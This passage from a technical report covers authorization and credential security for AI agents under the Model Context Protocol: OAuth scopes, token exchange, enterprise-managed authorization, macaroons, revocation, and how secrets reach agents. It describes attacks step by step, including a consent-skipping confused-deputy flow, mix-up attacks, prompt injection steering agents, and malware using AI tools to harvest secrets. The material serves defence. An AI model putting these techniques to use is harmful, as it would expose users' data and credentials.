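The rules for choosing scopes favor convenience in two places. A client first requests the scopes listed in the server's refusal, but if none are listed, it requests every scope the server advertises. The reason given in the November 2025 version of Model Context Protocol is that general-purpose clients rarely know which scopes they need. During step-up, the client requests its old scopes along with the new ones. If the manager's assistant later needs `mail:read` for one question, it gets a token for both reading and sending, and it keeps the reading permission after answering the question. This avoids repeated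 trips to the consent page, but the token accumulates permissions over a long task.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification through its 2025 versions. The protocol's *Key Changes* covers the July 2026 version.

| Version | Main change to authorization |
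|---|---|
| November 2024 | No requirements, since most servers ran on the user's own machine |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 with PKCE; clients should be able to register themselves automatically |
| June 2025 | MCP servers must say where their authorization server is and check each token's audience |
| November 2025 | Metadata documents become the preferred way for clients to identify themselves |
| July 2026 | Clients check which server issued a code; automatic registration is deprecated |

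The July 2026 issuer check closes what the Model Context Protocol blog calls "an authorization-server mix-up hole". A client that connects to many MCP servers also deals with many authorization servers, and one of them may be hostile. In a mix-up attack, the hostile server gets the client to send it a code that an honest server issued. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the client sends v along with the code. Comparing issuer names reveals the switch before the client sends either. But authorization servers "should" include their name and are not required to. If a server neither includes its name nor advertises that it does, the client proceeds without the check. The maintainers expect a later version to make the name compulsory.

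For similar reasons, a client must now use any credentials it has registered only with the authorization server that issued them.

According to slides from the IETF, MCP clients may connect to any server a user picks, but a developer can't register an application in advance with an authorization server they have no relationship with. Automatic registration, officially Dynamic Client Registration, solved this by letting a client register itself, with a name and redirect address of its own choosing. However, an attacker's program could register the same way under a familiar name. A metadata document instead ties the name to a web domain, and the same document works at every authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* still permits automatic registration for older servers.

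A desktop program's redirect address usually points to the user's own computer, where any program can use it, so an impostor can present a well-known assistant's metadata document as its own. The authorization server must therefore display the redirect address's hostname, and should add a warning when that address points to the user's computer.

Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, stresses that none of this is new to OAuth and that companies with existing identity systems will recognize all of it. That is reassuring about the design, but it also means that developers new to OAuth now have to get many old, intricate rules right.

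### How many servers require a token

Authorization is optional in the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, as it was in the June 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The requirements apply only to servers that support authorization. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) describes OAuth as mandatory for hosted servers since June 2025, but the official text doesn't support this. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) correctly describes OAuth as optional.

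Three measurements of public servers give very different pictures:

| Study | Servers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers, found through search engines for internet-connected systems | 40.55% no authentication, 30.45% OAuth, 29% a fixed token or API key |
| Padilla | 414 servers, tested in July 2026 | 91.8% without OAuth |
| Sohail | 76 reachable servers from two registries, June 2025 | 83% required authentication |

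Much of the difference comes from how the researchers found their servers. Of Sohail's 76 servers, 56 ran on one hosting platform, Smithery, which adds its own authorization to everything it hosts. Only half of the other 20 required authentication. Padilla's tests called the servers' tools, so a server that rejects unauthenticated callers was probably less likely to be among the 414. A server without OAuth may also use an API key instead. The figures from Zhou and colleagues are the best guide to the public internet, though they miss servers on private networks.

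Some servers can reasonably be left open. A server that gives out train times hardly needs a token, and most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations. But one was a company's internal customer database, from which anyone could retrieve more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

Supporting OAuth is also no guarantee of doing it properly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that use it and found at least one flaw in every one:

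- 114 let an anonymous client register any redirect address.
- 81 allowed clients to leave out PKCE or use a weak form of it.
- 72 had consent pages that didn't show the redirect address.

The researchers tested only servers with automatic registration, because they couldn't set up the others by machine. The 119 servers were therefore not a random sample, and the first figure in particular is weak evidence about servers without automatic registration. OAuth is also hard to get right elsewhere. The paper cites an earlier test of 100 OAuth providers, of which 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed. Still, the PKCE result is discouraging, because the specification has relied on PKCE since its first version with OAuth and the authorization server can enforce it with a simple check.

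### Forwarding a client's token to another service

Many MCP servers call other services. The mail service's MCP server, for example, might call a separate calendar service to find out when Alice is free. In the sample of 119 servers, 81 connected to another service that had its own authorization system.

The specification forbids token passthrough, in which the MCP server takes the token that the client sent and passes it on to the calendar service. Passthrough is easy to build, but it usually involves two errors: the MCP server accepts a token without checking that the token was meant for it, and the calendar service then accepts that token from a program that was never supposed to have it.

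Model Context Protocol lists several consequences:

- A thief with a token stolen from one service can use the MCP server as a route to another.
- If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can use its tokens at the rest.
- Limits that depend on who is calling, such as a cap on requests per minute, may stop working.
- The second service's logs may show the wrong caller, so investigators can't easily reconstruct what happened.

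This is another confused deputy problem. The calendar service may treat the token as already checked by the MCP server when no check has taken place.

Under the specification, the MCP server rejects any token with the wrong audience and acts as a client to obtain a separate token for the calendar service. Getting that token without asking the manager for consent again requires an additional mechanism, such as token exchange, which falls under delegation.

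### When an old consent serves a new client

The other failure involves the manager's consent. Suppose an MCP server gives many different agent applications access to one file-storage service. The storage service doesn't let clients register themselves, so the MCP server uses a single fixed client ID there for all of them. Model Context Protocol describes how an attacker can exploit this arrangement:

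1. The manager connects a legitimate assistant and approves the MCP server on the storage service's consent page. The storage service leaves a cookie in the manager's browser, so that it needn't ask again.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the MCP server and gives a redirect address that the attacker controls.
3. The attacker gets the manager to click a link that starts an authorization for the new client.
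4. The storage service sees the familiar client ID and the cookie, and skips its consent page.
5. The MCP server receives the storage service's approval, issues a code of its own and sends it to the attacker's address.

The attacker can then exchange the code for a token and open the manager's files through the MCP server. The manager agreed to let one assistant use the MCP server, but the storage service recorded only that the manager trusts the MCP server. PKCE doesn't prevent this either, because it ties the code to whoever started the flow, in this case the attacker.

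To fix this, the MCP server has to ask for consent itself, separately for each client, before it sends the browser to the storage service. Its consent page has to name the client, list the access it wants and show where the code will go. The server also has to compare the redirect address character by character with the one the client registered. The manager would then have a chance to notice the unfamiliar name and address, but might well click "Approve" anyway.

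Replacing automatic registration with metadata documents makes the attacker's client easier to identify. The consent page is still necessary, because the attacker can publish a metadata document too.

### A valid token for a forbidden email

Even if every server follows the specification, the token may allow too much. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that has permission to send one approved summary to Alice, a contact at a partner company. The policy correctly specifies both the summary and the recipient, but the mail service offers only a general permission to send mail, so that is what the token contains. If the assistant sends the summary to Bob, or a confidential file to Alice, the mail service finds the token valid and delivers the message.

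No component made a mistake in its own work. The restriction disappeared when someone translated the policy into a scope. Zhou and Zhang express what should hold as

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here P is the approved policy, M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it, and E(M(P)) is everything they allow to happen. The function α translates these effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is what the policy permits. In the example, ⟦P⟧ contains only one kind of event, sending the summary to Alice. The left side contains any message to anyone, so the condition fails. An implementation may block more than the policy does, which prevents some useful work, but it may not allow more.

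The mail service could define narrower scopes, such as one for sending only within the company. It can't sensibly define one for every recipient and document, because the service chooses scope names in advance, and Alice's summary didn't exist then. Scopes work better for a few fixed levels. Model Context Protocol lets a server use a call's arguments to determine which scopes the call needs, so the shop's refund server could require `refunds:issue` for refunds up to $50 and a second scope, which the support agent never gets, for anything larger.

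### Rich Authorization Requests

Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that the IETF published in 2023 as RFC 9396, replaces or supplements the scope with a structured description of what the client wants to do. For Alice's summary it could look like this:

```json
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "send_message",
  "locations": ["https://mcp.mail.example"],
  "actions": ["send"],
  "recipient": "alice@partner.example",
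  "content_hash": "9f2c41...",
  "max_messages": 1
}]
```

The standard defines `type`, `locations` and `actions`. The mail service would have to define the other fields and how to interpret them. The `content_hash` is a fingerprint of the approved text, so changing a word would change the value.

The client sends this description when it requests authorization. The authorization server can show the manager the recipient on the consent page, and it refuses types of request that it doesn't recognize. After approval, the server attaches the description to the token or provides it when the mail service queries the server about the token. The mail service then checks each message against the description and rejects a message to Bob.

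The MCP specification doesn't list Rich Authorization Requests among the standards it builds on. A mail service could support them, but an ordinary MCP client might not be able to send them.

### Richer tokens or checks at the service

A detailed token contains its own restrictions, so once the manager approves the exact message, the mail service can enforce that approval without any information about the shop's policies. A stolen token is also of little use if it can only send Alice a summary she was already going to receive.

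A token describes what was true when the authorization server issued it. `max_messages: 1` works only if the mail service records whether it has already sent the message. Similarly, the shop has to track refunds to enforce a total limit of $50 on an order, because the token can state the limit but doesn't show what the shop has refunded since the token was issued.

Detailed tokens also need more of the user's attention. An assistant that sends thirty emails a day would need thirty approvals or one description that covers them all, which would soon be about as broad as `mail:send`. If the assistant corrects a typo in the summary, the fingerprint changes and the manager has to approve again. The fields of a signed token are also usually readable, so Alice's address may be visible wherever the token appears.

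A check at the service uses current information, and any change to its rule takes effect immediately. For refunds this is clearly better, because the shop runs the refund tool and has records of the order, the price and earlier refunds. The token only has to establish which agent is calling and that it may issue refunds at all.

The mail service is harder to restrict because another company runs it and it has no information that the summary was meant only for Alice. If it doesn't accept detailed tokens, Zhou and Zhang propose enforcing the restriction before the request reaches it. They suggest that each tool come with an "effect contract" describing what data it may send and who may receive it, so that a checker can compare a proposed call with the policy. The checker is reliable only if the contract is accurate and complete. If a mail tool's contract omits the blind-copy field, a message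 to Alice with a hidden copy to Bob would pass.

For a single recipient, the shop can more simply write a small mail tool that takes no recipient argument, compares the text with the approved summary, and sends only to Alice. The tool holds the broad `mail:send` token. This works as long as the assistant can't read the token and use it directly.

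## Delegating part of a person's authority to an agent

Delegation means passing part of one principal's authority to another and recording the link between them. Agents often get the authority without the record, so when a manager's assistant sends an email with a valid token, the mail service may be unable to tell whether the manager or the assistant sent it.

### Three ways to act for someone

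Suppose the assistant emails Alice, the contact at the partner company. How the assistant gained access determines what the mail service can log and what someone can later revoke.

| Arrangement | Log entry | What someone can revoke |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant uses the manager's own login | "Manager emailed Alice" | The login, which also locks out the manager |
| The assistant has its own account | "Assistant emailed Alice" | The assistant's account, for everyone it works for |
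| The assistant acts on the manager's behalf, with both named | "Assistant, for manager, emailed Alice" | This assistant's access to this manager's mail |

Replacing the password with an access token limits what the assistant can do, but the log entry stays the same if the token names only the manager. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues call this impersonation in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, because within the token's limits the service can't distinguish the assistant from the manager. Services often log an agent's calls exactly like the user's own, according to South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online sign-in. If a confidential file reaches Alice, the manager then can't use the log to show that the assistant sent it.

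Giving an agent its own account works well for the shop's support agent, which issues refunds on the shop's authority and doesn't act for any individual. It works less well for an assistant shared by a whole team, because the assistant needs access to everything that any member may ask about. A warehouse worker could ask it for the payroll and get an answer, since the payroll system would check only the agent's permissions. South recommends matching an agent's permissions to those of the people who will see its output, but adds that no popular protocol supports an agent shared by people with different permissions.

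When a request identifies both the worker and the assistant, the service can check both sets of permissions. It can refuse the payroll request because the worker isn't allowed to read payroll, even though the assistant is.

### The case for separate identities

South, Marro and colleagues (2025) say in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person granted the permissions the agent is using. The service can't verify any of these from a shared login.

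An invented example shows the risk of letting an agent sign in as the person it works for. A doctor's diagnostic agent signs in to a telemedicine portal as the doctor. The portal gives it the full patient record, including a specialist's video assessment, but the agent can process only text. It skips the video and adds a standard warning that it did not use all the information. The doctor overlooks the warning and may choose the wrong treatment. If the portal had received information about the agent's limits, it could have requested that a person review the video. Giving the agent its own identity would not have been enough, because the portal would also have needed a rule for agents that can't process video.

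The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) puts more weight on accountability. NIST's *Back to the Future*, published in August 2026, says that people sharing their own credentials with agents has quickly become common. The practice is especially harmful in finance and health care, where an organization may have to prove who carried out a transaction. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. It also objects to agents running under a developer's account on a laptop, because every command then counts as the developer's.

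Separate identities also help keep different parts of a person's life apart. South and colleagues suggest giving an assistant one credential for work and another for private tasks, so that a service can stop it from filling in a personal form with information from work documents.

### What a separate identity leaves unsolved

An agent with a verified identity can still do the wrong thing. SPIFFE, a framework that gives running programs short-lived identities they can prove to one another, is one candidate for identifying agents. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the available standards, classes it as an identity layer with no authorization. If injected text causes an agent to email a confidential file, SPIFFE can help establish which agent sent it, but it doesn't control whether the agent is allowed to send it.

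SPIFFE also depends on control of the machines where a program runs. A company can vouch for an agent in its own data center, but an outside mail service can't inspect that data center. South argues that agents need identities that other organizations can verify, and warns that vendors are building incompatible systems, so an agent might end up with dozens of identities.

It is also unclear what an agent's identity should refer to, because a company can change the agent's model, instructions and tools in an afternoon and keep its name. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public whether the description attached to an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on the task. South would include the model, its version and its capabilities, so that a service could treat a new version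 with more caution.

Identifying the agent also has drawbacks for users. A token that names both the manager and the assistant reveals to every service which assistant the manager uses. Jones and colleagues advise including as little personal data as possible and sometimes using a pseudonym. Many websites also block bots by the names they report, so an agent that uses its owner's login may get in where one that identifies itself does not. South and colleagues hope that websites will admit agents linked to verified people. Until they do, many users will probably keep sharing passwords, and NIST concedes that secure methods also have to be easy for consumers to use.

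These are good reasons not to expect a universal agent identity soon, but much weaker reasons for a company to let agents use its employees' logins. The company can give each agent a separate account in its own systems, with a named owner, before there is any agreement on how agents should identify themselves to outside parties.

### Exchanging a token for one that names the agent

OAuth has had a way to name both the person and the agent since 2020, when the IETF published token exchange as RFC 8693. A program gives the authorization server one token and receives another that suits a different service or a narrower purpose.

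Suppose the assistant asks the mail service's MCP server to propose a meeting with Alice. The server has to look at the manager's calendar, which is on a separate service, and it must not forward the assistant's token there. If both services trust the same authorization server, the exchange works as follows:

1. The MCP server authenticates to the authorization server with its own credentials.
2. It sends the token it received from the assistant as the `subject_token`, which represents the manager, and a token of its own as the `actor_token`. It also specifies the calendar service and the scope `calendar:read`.
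3. The authorization server validates both tokens and decides whether this server may act for this manager. The manager's token can include a `may_act` field that identifies who may.
4. The authorization server issues a new token for the calendar service.

Decoded, the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.mail.example",
  "aud": "https://calendar.example",
  "sub": "manager@mugshop.example",
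  "scope": "calendar:read",
  "exp": 1796465700,
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://mcp.mail.example",
    "act": { "sub": "https://assistant.example/client.json" }
  }
}
```

The top-level `sub` field still names the manager. The outer `act` field identifies the current actor, here the MCP server, and the inner one identifies the assistant that called the server. The calendar service can log all three.

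However, the standard lets a service base its decision only on the top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed only for information. If the shop wants to keep an unapproved assistant away from the calendar, the authorization server has to refuse the exchange.

Token exchange also doesn't guarantee that the token will name the agent. If the MCP server leaves out the `actor_token`, it can get only an impersonation token. Even if the MCP server includes the `actor_token`, the authorization server decides whether to issue a token that names both the person and the agent.

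Two other mistakes can make a token exchange grant too much power. An authorization server that doesn't authenticate the program making the request lets anyone with a stolen token exchange it for others. And a request that lists several scopes and several services covers every combination of them. A program that needs to read the calendar and send mail might request `read` and `write` for both services, which would also let it change the calendar and read the mail. Requesting each permission in a separate exchange avoids this.

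### Access managed by an employer

The calendar example is easy because both services trust one authorization server. The shop's staff may use services from a dozen companies, each with its own authorization server. Under ordinary MCP authorization, every employee has to approve every connection.

An MCP extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization moves that decision to the employer's identity provider, the service where staff sign in to their work accounts. Carleton (2026) announced in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* on June 18, 2026 that the extension was stable. It relies on a signed document called the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG), which the identity provider uses to vouch for a user to another company's authorization server.

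Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* gives the sequence. Suppose the manager wants to use an AI application with a project tracker:

1. **Sign-in.** The manager signs in to the application through the shop's identity provider. The application receives an identity assertion, a signed statement of who signed in, and keeps it.
2. **Exchange.** The application sends the assertion to the identity provider and requests an ID-JAG for the tracker. The identity provider checks the shop's policy, such as which groups may use the tracker. If the policy forbids access, the process ends here.
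3. **Presentation.** The application sends the ID-JAG to the tracker's authorization server.
4. **Access token.** That server validates the ID-JAG and issues an ordinary access token, which the application uses to call the tracker's MCP server.

The manager never sees a consent page for the tracker. Atlassian, which offered this for its own MCP server as a private beta, says its authorization server checks in the last step that a trusted identity provider signed the ID-JAG, that the ID-JAG is addressed to Atlassian and still fresh, and that the application presenting it is the one it names. Atlassian then applies its own policy and may grant narrower scopes than the application requested, even with the employer's approval.

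Atlassian also has to match the person in the ID-JAG to one of its accounts, which it found difficult. Identity providers may identify the same employee by an internal number, an email address or something else. The extension's documentation recommends matching on the stable identifier and using the email address only to find older accounts. A company may give a former employee's address to a newcomer, who could inherit the old account if Atlassian checked the address first.

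The ID-JAG identifies both the person and the application, which is better than a shared login. But the application's identifier may cover every agent that runs in it. If the manager has one agent sorting bug reports and another writing a budget, the tracker may receive the same application identifier for both.

### Control by the employer or consent by each user

The employer has a better claim than the employee to decide who can access company data. An employee who approves access to the company's project tracker is sharing the company's data, often without knowing what the scopes mean. Tabata and Obuchi (2026), in *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak*, add that constant prompts lead people to approve requests blindly. Individual consent also creates work when an employee leaves, because someone has to find and revoke each connection the employee made.

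Central control has its own risks. An administrator who approves the wrong application exposes what everyone can reach, whereas an employee who clicks "Approve" too readily exposes only what that employee can reach. Atlassian advertises the convenience of having the connection ready when the user signs in, but an employee may then not realize that the assistant can read the tracker. Each extra connection also increases the data that can be stolen through injected text, as the leak through GitHub showed. And an employer should not be approving access to an employee's private email or bank account. According to Model Context Protocol itself, individual consent is ideal for consumer applications.

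The shop can combine the two. The identity provider would limit what each employee's agents may reach, and the application would request an ID-JAG only after the employee turns on a connection for a task. This adds a click, but the employee at least knows which systems the agent can use.

Neither kind of approval covers what the agent does after it connects. InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* stresses that the extension controls who may connect and with what scope, but doesn't inspect individual actions. An agent with permission to edit projects can still close the wrong one.

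### Where the standards stand

Enterprise-managed authorization is probably the most widely adopted result of this work so far. InfoQ reports support from applications including Anthropic's Claude products and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, and from services including Asana, Canva, Figma and Linear. Okta was the first identity provider to support it. Support in Keycloak, an open-source alternative, was still experimental in September, and its developers advised against using it in production. The MCP extension is stable, but it depends on ID-JAG, which is still an IETF draft.

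The way tokens identify agents is less settled. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that no specification defines how to use the `act` field consistently across different kinds of token, or how to indicate whether an actor is an AI agent or some other program. This proposal is an individual draft from April 2026 with an expiry date of November 1. *AI Identity* describes another IETF draft, AIMS, as more comprehensive because it covers an agent's whole life and gives it a dual identity, but finds that it leaves key security questions open. For consumers, the FIDO Alliance, known for its work on replacing passwords, is looking at credentials that bind an agent to its user. NIST considers that work early-stage.

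NIST's own project began with the February concept paper, which drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project starts with agents inside companies and postpones the harder problem of agents from untrusted outsiders. In September, NIST (2026) finalized separate guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten design principles.

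Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarizes the principles. Each agent should have an identity that is distinct from those of the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should get involved when the stakes rise, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST admits that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It plans a practice guide with working examples, but the project was still collecting comments in November.

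### Handing work to a helper agent

An agent can also delegate. Suppose the customer with the broken mug has a long delivery history, and the shop's support agent starts a helper to read it and report whether the parcel was damaged in transit. The helper needs to read one order, but it doesn't need the support agent's ability to issue refunds.

Authority should only shrink along such a chain. If A<sub>0</sub> is the set of actions the shop allows the support agent, A<sub>1</sub> what the helper may do, and A<sub>2</sub> what a helper of the helper may do, then

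A<sub>0</sub> ⊇ A<sub>1</sub> ⊇ A<sub>2</sub> ⊇ …

Token exchange can produce a narrower token at each step, but the standard doesn't require it, so the authorization server has to enforce the narrowing. South lists chains of agents among the main open problems because they lack clear mechanisms for reducing scope.

The rule also fails if the helper has another source of authority. Surapani and colleagues warn that sub-agents may have independent credentials and separate memories. If the helper's environment contains the payment key, giving it a read-only token for the order restricts it very little.

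### Macaroons

Macaroons are tokens that any holder can restrict further without contacting the service that issued them. Researchers, most of them at Google, introduced macaroons in 2014. The tokens rely on HMAC, a keyed hash function that combines a key with text to produce a short value. Nobody can compute the value without the key, and the value doesn't reveal the key.

Suppose one service at the shop handles both orders and refunds, and has a secret key K. It issues token 7731 for the support agent. When a customer signs in, the shop's application adds a restriction that limits the token to that customer's orders. Before it starts the helper, the application adds three more restrictions.

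```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "token 7731")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "customer = 204")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "action = read")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "order = 1182")
s4 = HMAC(s3, "time < 10:10")
```

Each result is the key for the next line. The support agent's token contains the name "token 7731", the customer restriction and s1. The helper's token contains the name, all four restrictions and s4, but none of the earlier values.

When the helper makes a call, the service starts from K, repeats the calculation with the restrictions listed in the token, and compares the result with s4. It then checks that the call satisfies every restriction.

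| What the helper tries before 10:10 | Result |
|---|---|
| Read order 1182 | Allowed |
| Refund order 1182 | Refused, because the action isn't "read" |
| Delete "action = read" from the token and request a refund | Refused, because the calculation no longer gives s4 |
| Add "action = refund" and request a refund | Refused, because the call must satisfy both restrictions, and "action = read" still fails |
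| Add "field = tracking" and give the token to another helper | Allowed, and the other helper can read only the tracking data |

To remove "action = read" properly, the helper would need s1 to continue the calculation without that line. It has only s4, and working backward through the hash is impractical. It can always add a restriction, because calculating forward from s4 is easy.

The protection depends on keeping the two tokens separate, because the helper can use the support agent's token if the application puts it in a memory that the helper can read. An ordinary macaroon is also a bearer token, so anyone who steals one can use it within its restrictions.

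Macaroons avoid the request to the authorization server that token exchange requires each time an agent starts a helper, but they leave no central record of the delegation. The shop's log would show a call with token 7731 but not which helper made it, unless the application adds a restriction that identifies the helper. Any service that checks a macaroon also needs K, and with K it could create unrestricted tokens. This is fine when the shop issues and checks its own tokens but awkward when one company checks tokens issued by another. Credentials with public-key signatures are better in that case, because a service can verify them without being able to issue them.

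Someone still has to choose the restrictions. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that selects scopes based on the meaning of the task and puts them into macaroons. If the selection wrongly includes refunds, the hash protects that limit from tampering but doesn't correct it.

Macaroons also do not restrict what the helper reports. Hostile text in the delivery notes could appear in its summary as a recommendation to refund $50, and the support agent can issue refunds. The rule on individual refund calls therefore has to apply whatever the helper writes.

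### What revocation stops and what it cannot undo

Suppose the shop finds a problem with the support agent at 10:05 and revokes its access. Zhou and Zhang point out that the effect on each operation depends on how far it has progressed.

| State at 10:05 | Effect of revocation |
|---|---|
| The helper has not yet read the order | The service refuses the read |
| The helper has read the order and saved a summary | The summary remains until the shop deletes it |
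| A refund request timed out, and nobody knows whether it succeeded | The agent can't retry, but the original refund may still go through |
| The payment company has accepted a refund | The money moves unless the company can cancel it |
| An email has reached the customer | None |

The timeout is the most awkward case because the shop has to ask the payment company what happened and should count the $18 as spent until it gets an answer. Retries before the revocation can also cause trouble. A conventional program repeats the same request with the same identifier, so the payment company can recognize the duplicate. An agent may respond to a timeout by trying something else, such as two refunds of $9, which look like new requests.

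The first row of the table applies only if the service is notified of the revocation. According to the documentation for enterprise-managed authorization, revocation at the identity provider takes effect immediately across all applications. That is true of new ID-JAGs, but the tracker issues its own access token, which can keep working until it expires unless the tracker is notified. Token exchange has the same gap. Jones and colleagues explain that an exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, so revoking the manager's token doesn't automatically revoke the calendar token derived from it.

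Short token lifetimes limit the delay. Macaroons offer another remedy. Every token derived from the original keeps the name "token 7731", so the shop can block that name to stop the support agent and all its helpers at once. To stop only one helper, the shop needs a restriction unique to that helper.

When a company permanently retires an agent, South recommends revoking its current credentials and deleting its identity from every connected system. If the identity remains, the agent, or someone posing as it, could obtain new credentials. Companies already use a standard called SCIM to create and remove employees' accounts across services. SCIM could also be used to delete agents' identities, and an experimental extension adds a type of account for agents.

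### Delegation as a graph

Several agents may use the same helper, so delegation doesn't always form a simple chain. Suppose the shop's support agent and its warehouse agent share a records helper:

```
shop → support agent   → records helper   (read orders)
shop → warehouse agent → records helper   (read stock)
```

If the shop revokes the support agent's delegation, shutting down the helper it shares with the warehouse would also interrupt the warehouse's work. VERA, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, represents delegation as a graph and lets the shop revoke a single link. A shared agent stays accessible as long as at least one independent authorization path is valid.

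The helper should keep only the permissions that the remaining path supports. For each path, a system can take the permissions that every link on it allows, and then combine the results for all valid paths:

A(helper) = ⋃<sub>valid paths p</sub> ⋂<sub>links ℓ in p</sub> A(ℓ)

Before the revocation, the path through the support agent gives the helper permission to read orders, and the path through the warehouse agent gives it permission to read stock. Afterward, the helper has permission only to read stock.

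A graph doesn't record what the agents have already done. Another system in the survey, Bounded Agents, keeps a history of each session and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. The shop could use this to stop an agent from reading customer records and then posting to an outside website, even if the agent is allowed to do either alone. As with the limit on refunds, this works only if the system approves or rejects actions one at a time.

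Before the revocation, the records helper also has authority from two sources, like Hardy's compiler. It has permission to read orders only for the support agent's work, so it should not use that permission when the warehouse agent asks for a customer's order. Each call therefore has to identify the delegation path it relies on, and the service should ignore permissions from the other path.

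## Token services and brokers that keep secrets from the model

Besides limiting each agent's own token, the shop has to control which other secrets the agent can reach. It has two main tools for this. A token service exchanges one credential for another, usually narrower and shorter-lived, so the agent holds little worth stealing. A credential broker keeps the secrets outside the agent's environment and adds them to permitted requests.

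### How secrets reach an agent

Developers often pass keys to a program through environment variables. Programs that an agent starts usually inherit these variables, so any of them can read the keys. Removing the keys from one tool's environment may still leave them readable through another tool. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* described a flaw in the Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent automatically on a project's issues and proposed changes. The product could remove secrets from the environment of shell commands, but the agent's separate file-reading tool lacked that protection and could reach the key used for paid access to the model, even though the agent was reading issues written by strangers.

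Configuration files can also expose secrets to an agent, since those that list an application's MCP servers often contain the servers' keys. Source code folders contain similar files, so Anthropic warns that even read-only access to code can expose credentials, and suggests copying only the source files the agent needs. According to Microsoft, malware called s1ngularity took over AI command-line tools on victims' computers and used them to search for secrets, leaking about 2,000 secrets from 225 victims.

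An agent's own software can also write secrets to files. When a user approves a command in Claude Code with "Yes, and don't ask again", the program saves the exact command, including any password in it, in a file in the project folder. Claude Code sets Git on that computer to ignore the file, but this setting isn't copied with the project to other machines. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of such files. Ordinary scanners missed many of these secrets because the scanners look for the typical format of a key, and a password in a command can be any word.

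Users also paste keys into the chat. The application then resends those keys to the model at every step, and may save them in a transcript or the agent's memory. Apiiro found secrets in public copies of both.

Tool output can accidentally have the same effect, for instance when an error message includes a database address with its password. Other people may also be able to read that output. Pellera's *Threat Intel Report 2026 May* (2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which helps run cloud systems. Anyone with a free Azure account could watch another organization's agent in real time and read every message and response, including any passwords they contained.

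Once a secret is in the model's context, it can turn up in a later email, web request or code change. Tracking down every copy is rarely practical, so the owner should replace the secret.

### How common exposed credentials are

Most of the figures come from companies that sell products for finding or managing credentials, and large numbers are good for their business.

GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting leaked secrets, counted 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* also reports GitGuardian's finding that commits co-authored by Claude Code leaked secrets at about twice the baseline rate. The comparison was not controlled, and people who use coding agents may start more projects and connect more services. The article attributes the leaks more to the speed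 of the work than to the assistant.

Hush Security examined about 82,000 public configuration files with possible MCP settings. In 12% of the places where a file could hold a credential, it contained the credential itself instead of a reference to a safer store. About a quarter of the exposed credentials were of a type that gives broad access and never expires. Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* (2026) notes that the researchers didn't test the credentials, so some may no longer have worked.

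1Password, which is building a credential broker, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US companies in late May and early June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, 40% of developers give agents access to systems and secrets that persists after the task ends. Among developers who use agents, 33% said their company had had a breach or security incident tied to non-human identities with excessive privileges. Non-human identities include ordinary service accounts, so agents did not necessarily cause these incidents.

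The weakest evidence comes from Token Security, whose chief executive discusses its findings in the Help Net Security interview *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*. The company found that 51% of the external actions of agentic chatbots use hard-coded credentials, and that 65.4% of these chatbots have never been used but still have live access. The interview omits how many chatbots the company studied and how it chose them.

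Few independent measurements are available for comparison. The closest is a study of public MCP servers by Zhou and colleagues, which found that about 49% of the servers requiring authentication used a fixed token or API key and the rest used OAuth. That is close to Token Security's 51%, though Zhou and colleagues counted servers and Token Security counted chatbot actions. Neither study shows how many agents could read their keys, because an application can store a fixed key where the model can't read it.

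There is firmer evidence that thieves want these credentials. Google's security researchers found a criminal server with more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for AI services. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that credential thieves now also search the configuration files of AI development tools.

### A credential for one task

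Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud platform, has a token service called the Security Token Service, or STS. A program asks it for temporary credentials for a role, which is a named set of permissions. The program can attach a session policy to narrow them. The credentials then allow only what both permit:

A(session) = A(role) ∩ A(session policy)

Suppose the shop's manager asks an agent to summarize November's refunds. The reports are in AWS storage, and the shop's reporting role can read and change all of them. For this task, the application attaches the following policy:

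```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "s3:GetObject",
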